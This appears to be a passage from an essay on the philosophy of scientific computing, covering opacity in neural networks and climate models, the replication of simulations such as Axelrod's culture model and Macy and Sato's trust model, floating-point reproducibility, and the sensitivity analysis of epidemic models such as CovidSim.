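The philosopher Florian Boge (2022) distinguished two things people may not understand about a neural network. The first is how it learns, meaning how training changes the network in response to data. The second is what it has learned, meaning which features of the data it relies on. Two papers from 2026 develop these two points.

Stein and Raidl deal with the first. A researcher who has the training algorithm, settings, data and source code has a complete and accurate description of the learning process. They argue that, for three reasons, the researcher may still not understand the process.

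One source of opacity is sensitivity to the starting point. A neural network starts training with random weights, drawn from a distribution the researcher chooses. Stein and Raidl cite experiments in which changing only a parameter of that distribution determined whether a network learned. In other experiments, the choice of distribution changed the error on new examples by up to 12%.

Another is feedback. In each round of training, the program changes every weight by a simple rule:

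new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error with respect to that weight

The slope that determines how a weight changes depends on the current values of potentially all the other weights, so each change alters the slopes that determine the next changes. This is why researchers struggle to find a manageable theory of how individual weights develop in a realistic network, and have to generalize from experiments.

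The third source of opacity is sensitivity to the training data. In an experiment by Koh and Liang (2017), altering one training image in a way that people could not see reversed the network's predictions for 16 out of 30 test images, so nobody could have foreseen the reversals by looking at the altered image.

Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity in machine learning may be irreducible, since removing networks' sensitivity to small differences and their feedback would fundamentally change how they learn. Their examples show that full access to a network isn't enough to understand it, but they give less support to the claim that the opacity is irreducible. The atmosphere has both properties too, and meteorologists understand a good deal about it by working with pressure systems and fronts instead of individual molecules. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest that a coarser description of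 learning might help.

Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, draws on Humphreys's later work to discuss what networks learn. Scientists used to choose a program's features by hand. A psychiatrist working with brain scans might pick the thickness of the cortex, and any colleague would know what that was and why it might matter. A modern network can instead construct its own features from the raw image, and these often correspond to nothing psychiatrists have a name for. The network also spreads each feature over many units, and each unit contributes to many features, so nobody can say what any one number stands for. As a result, users may not notice when a network labels scans as cancerous because of non-medical information in the image.

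Ratti thinks Humphreys exaggerated how far a model's unfamiliar features push scientists out of science. Whether those features are a problem depends on the task. A biologist describing the mechanism of a cancer needs to know how the parts of the model correspond to genes and processes, but one who is only sorting tumors into types can compare the results with clinical and laboratory measurements. People also choose a network's data, its measure of success and much else, and they can examine those choices even when they can't interpret the features.

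### Decades of patches

Neural networks are opaque as soon as they are trained, but other programs become opaque gradually as people add to them. The best-known argument for this, in Lenhard and Winsberg's *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010), concerns climate models that simulate the circulation of the atmosphere and oceans. Such a model has several million lines of code, according to Jebeile and Crucifix's *Multi model ensembles in climate science* (2020). Modelers build it from sub-models for clouds, sea ice, vegetation and so on, and one might hope to understand the whole by understanding each sub-model separately.

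Lenhard and Winsberg give three reasons why that fails. The first, which they call fuzzy modularity, is that the sub-models influence one another continually while the program runs, so the simulated climate isn't the sum of their separate results. Modelers also develop and test each new sub-model against the ones already in place, so its design partly reflects theirs.

The second source of opacity is kludging. A kludge is a local fix that programmers add because it makes the program work, without any theoretical reason for it. Suppose a cloud sub-model reflects too much sunlight and leaves the simulated Earth too cold. A programmer under pressure adjusts the ocean sub-model to release a little more heat, which corrects the temperature. Ten years later, another team fixes the cloud sub-model. The simulated Earth is now too warm, and the improved cloud sub-model appears to be at fault.

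The third is generative entrenchment, a term from the philosopher William Wimsatt. Later parts of the program come to depend on earlier ones, including the kludges. Changing an early choice could then upset everything built on it, so modelers tend to leave it alone and work around it.

Lenhard and Winsberg conclude that scientists lack analytic understanding of these models, the ability to say how much each sub-model contributes to the model's successes and failures. Scientists therefore have to judge the model as a whole. This is a version of an old idea in the philosophy of science, that a failed prediction shows that at least one of a set of assumptions is wrong, but not which one.

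Lenhard and Winsberg also offered evidence from projects that compare climate models. The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project began in 1989, and 31 modeling groups took part. Its organizers hoped to trace the models' strengths and weaknesses to particular parts, but a 1998 review conceded that some errors remained unexplained. According to Lenhard and Winsberg, later projects postponed that goal or almost dropped it.

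O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, finds this evidence weak. The comparison projects involved dozens of models that differed in many ways at once, and knowledge of how each one worked was scattered across institutions, so diagnosis would have been difficult even if every team had completely understood its own model. Lenhard and Winsberg also admit that scientists did track down some errors, which doesn't fit well with the claim that scientists can't do this.

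O'Loughlin also gives good counterexamples. Scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research found that their model ran too hot when they gave it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the problem mainly to how it produced clouds. In a 1995 study, Gleckler and colleagues examined 15 models, some of which implied that the ocean carried heat in the wrong direction across much of the Southern Hemisphere. They suspected that clouds were the cause, and when they recalculated the heat transport with corrections from observed cloud effects, the direction was right.

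Defenders of Lenhard and Winsberg could object that neither study measured exactly how much of the error clouds caused, but O'Loughlin points out that this objection would apply to any diagnosis and would have made it pointless to look at the comparison projects. Analytic understanding of climate models seems possible in part, but very laborious. In the first example, the people who achieved it were working on their own model and had the computing time to run it hundreds of times. An outsider who downloads the code lacks their experience and, usually, their computers.

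### Would better engineering prevent it?

Newman (2015) argues in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt* that large programs are opaque when their developers fail to follow well-established software engineering practices, above all dividing a program into manageable components at the design stage. Programmers who take shortcuts early on, such as kludges, create "technical debt", which leads to errors and extra maintenance later. This kind of opacity isn't essential, because better work would have avoided it.

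Humphreys's defenders might point to the number of possible routes through a program. Each "if" in the code can send the computation one of two ways, so 30 independent ones allow more than a billion routes. Symons and Horner (2014) argue that this branching limits the usual ways of finding errors and sets software-intensive science apart from other science. Newman agrees that nobody can check every route, but thinks nobody needs to if the program is well designed, because its structure lets people find and correct errors one component at a time.

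*Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity* (2015) cites a study of a large commercial system over 17 years and six releases. Defects that involved more than one component took over 20 times as many changes to fix as defects in a single component, and were six to eight times as likely to survive into the next release. About 80% of these multi-component defects were concentrated in 20% of the components. If climate models are similar, modelers could make them much easier to understand by cleaning up a fairly small part of the code.

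That is a good argument about kludges, but it is less convincing about fuzzy modularity. Clouds affect the temperature of the ocean, and the ocean affects the clouds, so a realistic model has to let the two interact however neatly its programmers separate the code. Newman sympathizes with this point, though he thinks that when modelers add this realism, it makes their data less reliable. Lenhard (2018), in *Holism or the Erosion of Modularity*, argues that some tuning and kludging is inevitable in complex simulations, and that both erode the separation between modules. Newman can fairly say that much of the opacity in old scientific code is avoidable, but he hasn't shown that all of it is.

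### Four test cases

The table applies these definitions to four programs: the rainfall sum, the sealed pendulum program, a climate simulation with decades of patches, and a neural network whose weights anyone can download. The entries are for an outsider with the relevant skills, except in the row for Beisbart, whose definition concerns scientists who built the program.

| | Billion-step sum, code and data published | Short, clean program, kept secret | Simulation with decades of patches, code published | Large neural network, weights public |
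|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humphreys: relevant steps unknown | Depends on which steps are relevant | Opaque to outsiders | Opaque | Opaque |
| Durán and Formanek: steps can't be surveyed | Opaque | Opaque to outsiders | Opaque | Opaque |
| Beisbart: hard to understand why | Hardly opaque | Hardly opaque | Very opaque | Very opaque |
| Creel: functional transparency | Yes | No | Partial, because of kludges | Training method perhaps, learned rule no |
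| Structural transparency | Yes | No | Limited | Partial: arithmetic traceable |
| Run transparency | Yes, if the machine and settings are known | No | Only with records of the run | Not without the training data |
| Burrell: source of opacity | None, only length | Secrecy | Complexity | Complexity |
| Access | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, to the weights |
| Intelligibility | High | High | Low | Low |

The last two rows show that a model can be accessible without being intelligible, or the reverse. Outsiders have no access to the pendulum program, but they would understand it within minutes if they did, so publishing it would completely solve the problem. The patched simulation and the network's weights have already been published, and outsiders still understand little of either. A program can also be neither accessible nor intelligible, as is usually the case with closed language models.

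A sum too long for a person to work through is opaque according to Durán and Formanek. But a competent programmer could read, rewrite and modify its code in an afternoon, so the length of a computation need not be a problem.

Length alone does not make a model opaque in the sense premise 4 requires. Neither does a user's lack of skill, because if one user can't read code, someone else can.

Secrecy is the best candidate for what makes a model opaque. Outsiders can't inspect or change the pendulum program's formula. They could write their own pendulum program, but they couldn't know whether it worked like the secret one. Premise 4 is true in this case, so a critic would do better to attack premise 3, using the example of the physicist who never shows anyone her notes.

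When a model is opaque because it is complex, it matters what "inspect" means. If it only means reading the code or the weights, other people can inspect and even change both the patched simulation and the network, so premise 4 has to rest on the claim that they can't rebuild either one. If it means understanding, premise 4 is much more plausible, at least until someone does the kind of work the climate scientists did. But premise 3 would then imply that a model can't explain anything unless people other than its makers understand how it works.

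The reference to other people now adds very little to the argument. Even the makers of a large neural network don't understand what it has learned, so if the network fails to explain its target, it fails because nobody has the understanding that premise 1 already requires. A critic worried about complexity could drop premises 3 and 4 and argue directly from premise 1.

A critic can't take that shortcut in the argument about trust, because the argument's first premise doesn't require understanding. To apply the argument to a complex model with public code, the critic has to claim, against the reliabilists, that nobody can have grounds to believe the model's results without understanding how it works. The rainfall program doesn't support that claim, because the program is so easy to understand. The patched simulation and the neural network would test the claim.

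## Replication: running a model again and rebuilding it

Premise 3 of both arguments is that other people must be able to rebuild a model, as well as inspect and change it. The rainfall program is a simple example of what rebuilding can add. Anyone who reruns the version that kept its total in a 32-bit format will get the same wrong answer, about 98% too low. This is reproduction. It is good evidence that the reported result comes from the code, and it rules out a few mistakes, such as a typing error in the paper or a total left over from an older version of the program.

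The stated model, however, was to add up the readings. A second programmer who works from that description and happens to choose a 64-bit format will get the right total. The replication then fails, which exposes a choice that the first programmer never thought to mention. Agreement between the two totals would have been evidence that the result came from the stated model and not from an unstated coding choice.

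Neither kind of repetition shows that a model fits its target. Two people who independently program the simple pendulum formula will agree on the period of a one-meter pendulum, but both will be wrong about a real one that swings 60 degrees each way. Repetition can therefore help a user support the first premise of the argument about trust, that the pipeline computed the result correctly, but it doesn't supply a key.

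### How close is close enough?

A rebuilt model rarely gives exactly the same numbers as the original, so someone has to decide how much disagreement to accept. Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996), in *Aligning Simulation Models*, distinguished three standards:

- Numerical identity: the two models give exactly the same numbers.
- Distributional equivalence: over many runs, the two models give distributions of results that statistical tests can't tell apart.
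- Relational equivalence: the two models show the same relationship among their results, for example that some quantity falls as the population grows.

They arrived at these standards by trying to reproduce one model's results with another. Robert Axelrod's model of culture fills a square grid with "villages", each of which has five cultural attributes with 15 possible values each. The program repeatedly picks a village and one of its neighbors. If the two match on a randomly chosen attribute, the village copies one of the neighbor's other attributes, so similar villages influence each other more often. A run ends when every pair of neighbors is either identical or completely different, and the program counts the cultural regions that remain. Axelrod's most surprising result was that the number of regions first rises and then falls as the grid gets bigger.

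Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell had written a much larger simulated society, Sugarscape, whose agents move, eat, trade and fight. They switched most of this off and added Axelrod's rule, working from a draft of his paper and deliberately not using his code. Nobody expects models with random elements to produce identical numbers, so the team aimed for distributional equivalence.

The models passed 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was on the 20 × 20 grid, where Axelrod's model left an average of 16.25 regions and the modified Sugarscape left 9.23. The team traced the difference to the order in which agents acted. Sugarscape gave every agent one turn per round in shuffled order, whereas Axelrod's program picked an agent at random each time, so some could act several times before others acted at all. The team had noticed this difference at the start but thought it too small to matter. Once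 they removed it, the models agreed in every case.

Even before the correction, both models had fewer regions on the 20 × 20 grid than on the 10 × 10 grid, so they were already relationally equivalent on the point Axelrod cared about most. Whether the first attempt counts as a success depends on the standard of equivalence used.

Whether two models count as equivalent also depends on the number of runs. For each model, the team calculated the share of runs that ended with at most a given number of regions (the cumulative distribution), then found the largest gap between the two models' shares. With 40 runs of each model, any gap above 0.304 counted as a real difference, and the gap was 0.5. With 10 runs of each, the cutoff would have been about 0.6, and the same gap would have passed. Axtell and colleagues warned that researchers who want to show equivalence have an incentive to use small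 samples.

All this took about 60 hours, 23 for Axelrod and 37 for Axtell, even though the model fits in a few paragraphs. Epstein and Axtell also had to visit Axelrod to clear up ambiguities in his draft. Two months later, Axtell realized that Sugarscape had been changing the neighbor's culture instead of the active agent's, which matters at the edges of the grid because agents there have fewer neighbors.

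### When the same sum gives two answers

Even a model with no random elements can give different numbers when it is run again, because computers round their results and the rounding depends on details that papers don't mention. Yet Keyrouz and Mascagni, in *Scientific Software Sustainability*, describe the ease of getting the same numbers again as a core assumption behind the growth of scientific computing.

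Most scientific programs store numbers in double precision, a 64-bit format that keeps about 16 significant digits. It can't store 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 exactly, so the order in which a program adds them affects the answer:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

The two answers differ by 2⁻⁵³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is far too small to matter for most purposes. But suppose a program starts from each answer and repeatedly applies the rule x → 4x(1 − x), which Stein and Raidl used. Each step multiplies a tiny difference by the size of 4 − 8x, which is 0.8 at the first step and 3.68 at the second. Over many steps, the difference doubles per step on average. It reaches roughly 10⁻¹⁰ after 20 steps, 0.0001 after 40 and 0.1 after 50. Since x always lies between 0 and 1, the two runs are then unrelated. Using twice as many digits would delay this by only another 50 or 60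 steps.

The long-run statistics are much more stable. For almost every starting value, the share of steps on which x is below some number a provably converges to (2/π) arcsin √a. For a = 0.1 this is 20.5%. Two long runs should both come close to that figure and have an average near 0.5, even though their values of x at step 60 are completely different. The runs are distributionally equivalent but not numerically identical.

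The rule 4x(1 − x) can also be written as 4x − 4x², which is mathematically the same but rounds differently. Large simulations face the same problem. A compiler may rearrange the arithmetic to save time. A computer that splits a sum among many processors may add the pieces in whatever order they arrive, so the same code on the same machine can give different digits from one run to the next. Even reproduction can therefore fail when no one has made a mistake.

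Lenhard and Küster (2019), in *Reproducibility and the Concept of Numerical Solution*, argue that reproducibility is a severe problem for simulations and that it challenges the idea of a numerical solution. They think philosophers' accounts of simulation often leave out steps that affect the numbers. The small example supports their argument, because a run that starts at 0.6 has no single numerical solution at step 60. Each way of arranging the arithmetic gives a different one. The problem also affects established physics and chemistry. Lenhard, Stephan and Hasse (2024), in *The cost of prediction. How computational methods compromise reproducibility*, see a looming crisis in molecular simulation, which predicts the properties of substances by computing interactions between molecules.

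Such simulations are still useful, but this limits what their users can claim. A modeler who reports a long-run average should expect others to find nearly the same average, but nobody can be expected to reproduce the exact state of a chaotic system far into the future. Readers should treat a report of that state as one possible outcome.

### A model of trust that others could not rebuild

In 2002, Michael Macy and Yoshimichi Sato published a model meant to help explain why Americans are more likely than Japanese people to trust strangers. Its 1,000 agents lived in neighborhoods of 10 to 100 and repeatedly chose partners, either from their own neighborhood or from an open market. An agent could cooperate, cheat or walk away, and learned from what happened. When agents rarely changed neighborhoods, they trusted only their neighbors. With more mobility, they learned to tell which strangers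 were trustworthy. At very high mobility, trust in strangers collapsed, and Macy and Sato warned that American society might be vulnerable to the same collapse.

Will and Hegselmann (2008), in *A Replication That Failed*, rebuilt Macy and Sato's model from the published article. They had to guess where the article was unclear, such as on whether newcomers trusted their new neighbors or whether cheaters could fake signs of good character. In the rebuilt model, trust rose with mobility, as Macy and Sato had found, but it did not collapse even at maximum mobility.

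Macy and Sato (2008), in *Reply to Will and Hegselmann*, conceded that they should have described some details better. For example, they had written "strangers" where they meant "newcomers", and had not said how they rounded the number of neighborhoods. The two sides disagreed about whether Will and Hegselmann had asked for the source code, but Macy regretted not answering a follow-up email. He and Sato then posted the code publicly.

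They also argued that the failed replication helped their case, because their main aim was to explain the difference between the two countries, and a steady rise in trust does that better than a rise followed by a collapse. They described their simulations as "existence proofs" of how mobility could explain the difference "under specified scope conditions". This amounts to a how-possibly explanation, which requires only one set of conditions.

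That defense is fair if the conditions were in fact specified. Will (2009), in *Resolving a Replication That Failed*, studied the posted code and found an assumption that the original article never mentions. Agents who had just moved did not update their willingness to enter the market until they had spent a full round in their new neighborhood. Will thought the delay was probably unintended. He built a new version of the model that included it and got results close to the originals, but when he removed the delay, mobility had no effect on trust in strangers.

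Macy and Sato replied again in 2010. They accepted that the delay was unnecessary and said they would now prefer Will's version with a learning rate of 0.5 instead of 1.0, which halves each outcome's effect on an agent's behavior. With that change, trust nearly doubled as mobility rose from 0 to 0.2, then declined.

| Version | What was different | Effect of more mobility on trust in strangers |
|---|---|---|
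| Macy and Sato, 2002 | Original code, with the unstated delay | Rises, then collapses at very high mobility |
| Will and Hegselmann, 2008 | Rebuilt from the article | Rises, with no collapse |
| Will, 2009, first version | Rebuilt using the posted code, with the delay | Close to the original |
| Will, 2009, second version | Delay removed | None |
| Macy and Sato, 2010 | Delay removed, learning rate halved | Nearly doubles up to 0.2, then declines |

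Trust rises with mobility in four of the five versions, but this agreement may be weak evidence for the result, because the versions have a lot in common and Macy and Sato settled on a lower learning rate after Will had found no effect at the higher one. Their stated reason was that a lower rate compensates for removing the delay. Will noted that the model is highly sensitive to small changes in how agents learn. Finding out how far the result depends on such choices would require a sensitivity analysis, which varies them systematically.

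Rerunning Macy and Sato's code would not have exposed the problem, because the delay was part of the code. Will and Hegselmann's failed replication showed that the article left something out, but not what. Will found the cause by reading the code, then confirmed that it mattered by changing the code.

### How often published models can be rebuilt

The best numbers on how common such problems are come from systems biology, where researchers model processes inside cells and organisms. Tiwari, Kananathan and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducibility in systems biology modelling*, tried to rebuild 455 published models from 152 journals. All of the models consisted of ordinary differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time, and none had random elements, so they should have been among the easiest to rebuild.

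Tiwari and colleagues checked a file submitted by the original authors for 66 of the models and encoded the rest from their papers. They then ran each model in different software from the original. A model passed if it matched at least one of the paper's main simulation figures closely enough to leave the scientific conclusion unchanged. They call this reproducibility, but it is mostly replication in the sense used here.

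| Outcome | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worked directly from the published description | 233 | 51% |
| Worked after the team corrected apparent errors | 40 | 9% |
| Worked after the original authors helped | 13 | 3% |
| Never worked | 169 | 37% |

Many of the errors the team could correct were mundane, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, a missing term, or 0.01 printed instead of 0.001. Among the models that never worked, 99 had identifiable faults: 52 lacked parameter values, 44 lacked starting values and 36 had inconsistent equations, and some had more than one of these faults. The team couldn't find out why the other 70 failed.

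The study is much better evidence about how badly papers describe models than about how often the models' results are mistaken. It doesn't show that 37% of the results were wrong, because a paper may misprint a parameter that its authors entered correctly in their code. The team contacted authors about 90 models and heard back about only 27, and 13 of those 27 then worked. If the authors who didn't reply could have helped at the same rate, about 30 more models would have worked. That is a rough guess, since authors with well-kept records may be more likely to answer.

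The team chose models according to the priorities of BioModels, the public database they curate, rather than at random. They think the true failure rate is probably higher, because curators were less likely to select models that looked broken at first sight. The test was also lenient, since a model passed if it reproduced one figure. But some failures may have been the curators' own mistakes. The team spent about a week on each model on average, and few ordinary users would try as hard.

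More recent reviews don't offer much better data. *Making PBPK models more reproducible in practice*, a 2024 paper on models of how drugs move through the body, repeats a claim that more than 95% of over 1,200 biological models could not be reproduced. That failure rate is far higher than the one Tiwari and colleagues found, but its source is a personal communication, so readers can't check what counted as a failure. *Making Models That Matter* (Hancock, Anton and colleagues, 2026) says published systems-biology models are still often difficult to reproduce or reuse, but the failure rate it cites is the 37% from 2021.

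Aldana, Barak Ventura and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Social Systems*, recommend publishing code, partly because it specifies a model precisely. This would solve the problem of missing parameter values, but it does not guarantee that the description and the code agree. Macy and Sato's code, for example, specified the unwanted delay as precisely as the rest of the model. Of the 66 models whose authors had submitted files in a standard format, 29 still failed to work directly.

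### Errors that replicate and truths that don't

Suppose that a team does everything right and its replication matches the original perfectly. Both results may still be wrong for the same reason.

A rule even simpler than the last one shows how. The rule is to double a number, drop any whole-number part, and repeat. Starting from 0.6, exact arithmetic gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on forever. In double precision, the sequence looks right at first but reaches zero at step 53 and stays there. The computer stores 0.6 as a binary number with 53 digits after the point, and each doubling moves those digits one place to the left until none remain. Programmers working independently in different languages would all get zero at the same step, as long as they used double precision. Their results would be wrong even though they met the strictest of the three standards, numerical identity.

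Here the programmers wrote separate code but used the same number format. In other cases, supposedly separate teams use the same software package. Hinsen (2023), in *Establishing trust in automated reasoning*, warns that if everyone in a field uses one package, nobody is left to criticize it. Agreement between two programs is therefore better evidence when the programs have less in common. Researchers on the Dark Energy Survey found coding errors because they had two packages to compare.

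This creates some tension with the call to publish code, because someone who starts by copying the original program may copy its mistakes too. Axtell and colleagues avoided this by working from Axelrod's description, and Will and Hegselmann also had only an article to work from. It is sensible to rebuild the model from its description first and open the original code only if the results disagree, though this takes much longer than running a downloaded file.

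Agreement means even less when two models share their assumptions about the world. *The Case for Repeatable Analysis with Energy Economy Optimization Models* (DeCarolis, Hunter and Sreepathi 2020, first published in 2012) examines 12 models that governments and researchers use to plan energy systems decades ahead. At the time, outsiders could not replicate the published results of most of these models. No one can test a 30-year projection without waiting 30 years, so modelers often compare their models with one another instead. DeCarolis and colleagues call this a weak form of validation because it doesn't compare any model with the real world. They still want outsiders to be able to run the models, mainly to find bugs and hidden assumptions.

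Conversely, a true result may fail to replicate. Baumgaertner, Devezer and colleagues (2018), in *Openness and Reproducibility*, make this point with a population of black and white ravens. Suppose that 80% of the ravens are black and a lab looks at 10 of them. The chance of seeing exactly eight black ones, and so getting the true answer, is 45 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 30%. If one lab gets the true answer, a second lab using the same method has about a 70% chance of getting a different one. By contrast, if both labs use software that always returns 50%, whatever the ravens look like, their results will always match.

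Baumgaertner and colleagues are right that a single failure to replicate is weak evidence against a result until someone has worked out how often a true result would fail. A critic could object that requiring an exact match sets the bar too high, since no sensible scientist expects that of two small samples. A looser standard, such as overlapping margins of error, would let many more true results pass. But as Baumgaertner and colleagues recognize, accepting a range of values makes a claim less precise. At the extreme, the claim that between 0% and 100% of ravens are black would always replicate but gives no information.

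### Does replication require transparency?

Baumgaertner and colleagues also used their ravens to test the popular idea that openness makes results reproducible. They were writing about experiments in which a second team collects new data, but much of what they say applies to models.

Openness alone is not enough for replication. In one project, 29 teams received the same data and research question but chose their own statistical models, and their results differed widely. Complete openness isn't always necessary either. One lab might decide to look at 100 ravens, while another keeps looking until it has seen 20 white ones. The labs use different procedures and probability models, but both estimate the proportion of black ravens by dividing the number of black ravens by the total. The second lab doesn't need the first lab's data to do this, though anyone who wants to audit the first lab's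 calculation does.

Labs still have to share some information. If two labs never communicate and happen to get the same answer, neither can say it has confirmed the other's result. According to Baumgaertner and colleagues, the second lab has to know the first lab's result and the parts of its model and method that bear on that result. How much it has to know depends on the claim, and for a complicated model it may be nearly everything.

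So secrecy about code doesn't always prevent replication. If the makers of the sealed pendulum program published their formula but not their code, any physicist could rebuild the model in minutes. If they published only the figure of 2.006 seconds, a physicist could derive the same figure from Newton's laws. That would support the figure, although it wouldn't show how the program calculated it. In both cases, outsiders gain some grounds for believing the result without inspecting the program. The trust argument's third premise is therefore too strong if it requires access to the code.

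The premise is also too strong if it requires that people be able to rebuild the whole model in practice. Rebuilding and testing Axelrod's tiny model inside Sugarscape took about 60 hours, and *Countering reproducibility issues in mathematical models with software engineering techniques* mentions a model of part of the brain that took three months to reproduce. At that pace, no outsider will rebuild a climate model with several million lines of code from its description. If trust required this, nobody could trust any climate model, including those whose code is public and whose parts scientists have tested for decades. The premise would be easier to defend if it required only that outsiders be able to check the choices on which a result depends. Rebuilding is one way to find those choices, but Will found the crucial one in Macy and Sato's model by reading the code and removing that choice.

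## Modification: changing a model to see what its results depend on

Reading every line of a model's code may not show what its results depend on. Will found the hidden delay in Macy and Sato's code by reading it, but he had to remove the delay to learn that it mattered.

### What would have been different

On Woodward's account, knowing what an outcome depends on is the core of explaining it. Woodward (1997) uses the example of the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. At a distance r from the wire, the strength of the field is λ/(2πε₀r), where λ is the charge per meter and ε₀ is a constant. Physicists derive this from the wire's shape and charge together with Coulomb's law, which gives the force between charges. Hempel would say that the derivation explains the field because it gives us reason to expect it. Woodward thinks it explains the field because it also shows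 how the field would change under other conditions. For instance, the field would be half as strong at twice the distance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) states the account more exactly. To explain why an outcome E has a certain value, one needs a true causal generalization, E = f(C), and the actual value of C. Together, these must imply the value of E and show how E would differ if C had a different value. The generalization is causal if some intervention on C would change E, where an intervention is an experimental change to C that can affect E only through C.

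The requirement about other values of C rules out some bad explanations that Hempel's account allows. If nobody who takes birth control pills as directed gets pregnant, and a man takes them as directed, it follows that he won't get pregnant. But the pills don't explain this, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either.

Answers to such questions hold only within a certain range. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far it stretches, until it stretches so far that it breaks. Woodward calls a generalization invariant under the interventions for which it continues to hold. A model's user needs to know both the generalization and this range.

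In *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, the philosophers Kuorikoski and Ylikoski apply the account to models. For them, understanding a phenomenon is the ability to make correct what-if inferences about it, and it comes in degrees, depending on how many of these inferences a person can make and how precisely. A model has explanatory value if it helps its users make them. The reasoning can happen in someone's head, on a chessboard or in a computer, because they treat the modeler and the model together as the thing that understands.

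They also distinguish understanding a model from understanding something with it. A person who understands a model can tell how its results would change if its assumptions changed. To understand a city with the model, the person must also be able to draw correct conclusions about the city, which takes knowledge that isn't in the model.

If Kuorikoski and Ylikoski are right, being able to change a model matters more for explanation than being able to read it. For a short formula the two abilities hardly differ, because anyone who can read the formula for the wire can put other values into it on paper. But in a program with thousands of interacting parts, usually the only way to find out what a change would do is to make it and run the program. Reading is still useful for finding what to change, such as the hidden assumption about amplitude in the sealed pendulum program.

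### A false sense of understanding

Running a simulation many times can also mislead. Kuorikoski (2009), in *Simulation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that people who assess simulations often mistake the feeling of understanding for understanding. He wants them to judge simulations by explicit criteria of explanatory relevance instead.

A sociologist who downloads a ready-made simulation of a city can move some sliders and get answers within seconds. After a week she can predict what the program will do, and she may mistake this for knowledge of cities. If she doesn't know what its programmers assumed, she can't say how the results would change if some part worked differently, or which cities the program applies to. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski think that writing a simulation from scratch gives some protection against this mistake, because the programmer has to think about every assumption.

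*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski 2009) describes the best evidence for illusions of understanding, which comes from experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil and his colleagues. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood how various devices work. They then had to explain the devices in detail, answer questions that experts considered central, and read an expert's explanation. After each step they rated their original understanding again, and the ratings fell sharply. Many were shocked at how little they knew. People judged their knowledge of facts and procedures much more accurately.

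Ylikoski suspects that scientists have the same problem. Journals give detailed instructions for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations, and a scientist at the edge of a field has no expert answer to compare with her own. This is plausible, but Keil tested ordinary people, and Ylikoski offers his claims about scientists as hypotheses. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* goes further, claiming that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do. *Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding* replies that this mistakes the limitations of individuals for failures of science as a whole. The reply has a point about models, because a second team may ask what-if questions that the first did not consider. A modeler working alone can also test her understanding by writing down what she expects a change to do before she runs it.

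### Changing a number or changing the structure

A user can change a model's parameter values or its structure, meaning its parts and how they affect one another. The formula for the wire covers changes in charge and distance, which are parameters, but it doesn't apply to a wire bent into a loop. A physicist has to derive a new formula for the loop from Coulomb's law.

A simple model of epidemics shows why the difference matters. Let z be the share of a population that catches a disease before an unchecked epidemic dies out, and let R₀ be the number of people each case infects at the start, when nobody is immune. Then:

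z = 1 − exp(−R₀z)

The equation assumes that everyone who catches the disease exposes R₀ people picked at random, some of whom have already had it. If a share z of the population catches it, the average person is exposed R₀z times. Since the exposures fall at random, a share exp(−R₀z) of the population is never exposed. These are the people who never catch the disease, so this share equals 1 − z.

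An R₀ of 1.5 gives a z of about 58%, an R₀ of 2 gives 80%, and an R₀ of 3 gives 94%. Above 1, the higher R₀ already is, the less a further increase changes the result. Raising it from 1.5 to 1.6 adds about six percentage points to the share infected, but raising it from 3 to 3.1 adds less than one. If R₀ is 1 or below, there is no large epidemic.

All these answers depend on the assumption that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Suppose instead that the population consists of two equal halves that never meet, and that each case infects three people in one half but only one in the other. The average is still 2, but the disease infects 94% of the first half and almost nobody in the second, or 47% of the whole population. Someone who knew only the total could make the original equation match it by setting R₀ to 1.35. But because that model has the wrong structure, it would give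 the wrong result if people halved their contacts.

| Model | Share infected | Share infected if contacts halve |
|---|---|---|
| One mixed population, R₀ = 2 | 80% | No large epidemic |
| Two separate halves, R₀ = 3 and R₀ = 1 | 47% | 29% |
| One mixed population, R₀ = 1.35 | 47% | No large epidemic |

A government that relied on the equation with R₀ set to 1.35 would expect halving contacts to stop the epidemic. If the population was really divided, more than a quarter of it would still catch the disease. No change to R₀ could have revealed this, because the equation has no parameter for who meets whom.

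*Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026) tests both kinds of change on a COVID-19 simulation. Of four parameters, R₀ had the largest effect on the peak infection rate. Among the structural changes, letting immunity fade over 180 days, rather than making it permanent, raised the peak by 22.3% and added 15,240 deaths. Replacing random mixing with a network of contacts raised the peak by 14.9%. Dividing the population in the simple equation, however, made the epidemic smaller, so modelers can't assume that more realistic mixing always changes the result in the same direction.

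### The 940 inputs of CovidSim

CovidSim, which Imperial College London adapted from its earlier model of pandemic influenza, simulates individual people who meet at home, school, university and work. In March 2020, its results helped turn British policy toward suppressing the coronavirus. For an R₀ of 2.4 and no countermeasures, Imperial's report predicted that 81% of the population would be infected. The simple equation gives 88%, presumably because it leaves out the households and workplaces where people keep meeting the same few others.

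In 2021, computational scientists from Amsterdam, London and Poznań published a study of how far CovidSim's predictions depend on its parameters. They counted 940 parameters and, with advice from the Imperial developers, picked 60 to vary in three exploratory rounds. They kept the 19 that mattered in at least one round. They gave each of these a range based on data or expert opinion, treated every value in the range as equally likely, and ran the program about 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. In both scenarios, the government isolated cases, quarantined households, and switched social distancing and school closures on and off according to the number of new intensive-care patients.

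The predictions varied widely with the inputs. In the stricter scenario, Imperial's report had predicted 8,700 deaths. The team's average was almost double the prediction from the standard settings, and a few unlikely combinations of inputs gave five or six times as many deaths as the report. In the other scenario, the model reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days with the standard settings, but in fewer than 200 days with other reasonable settings.

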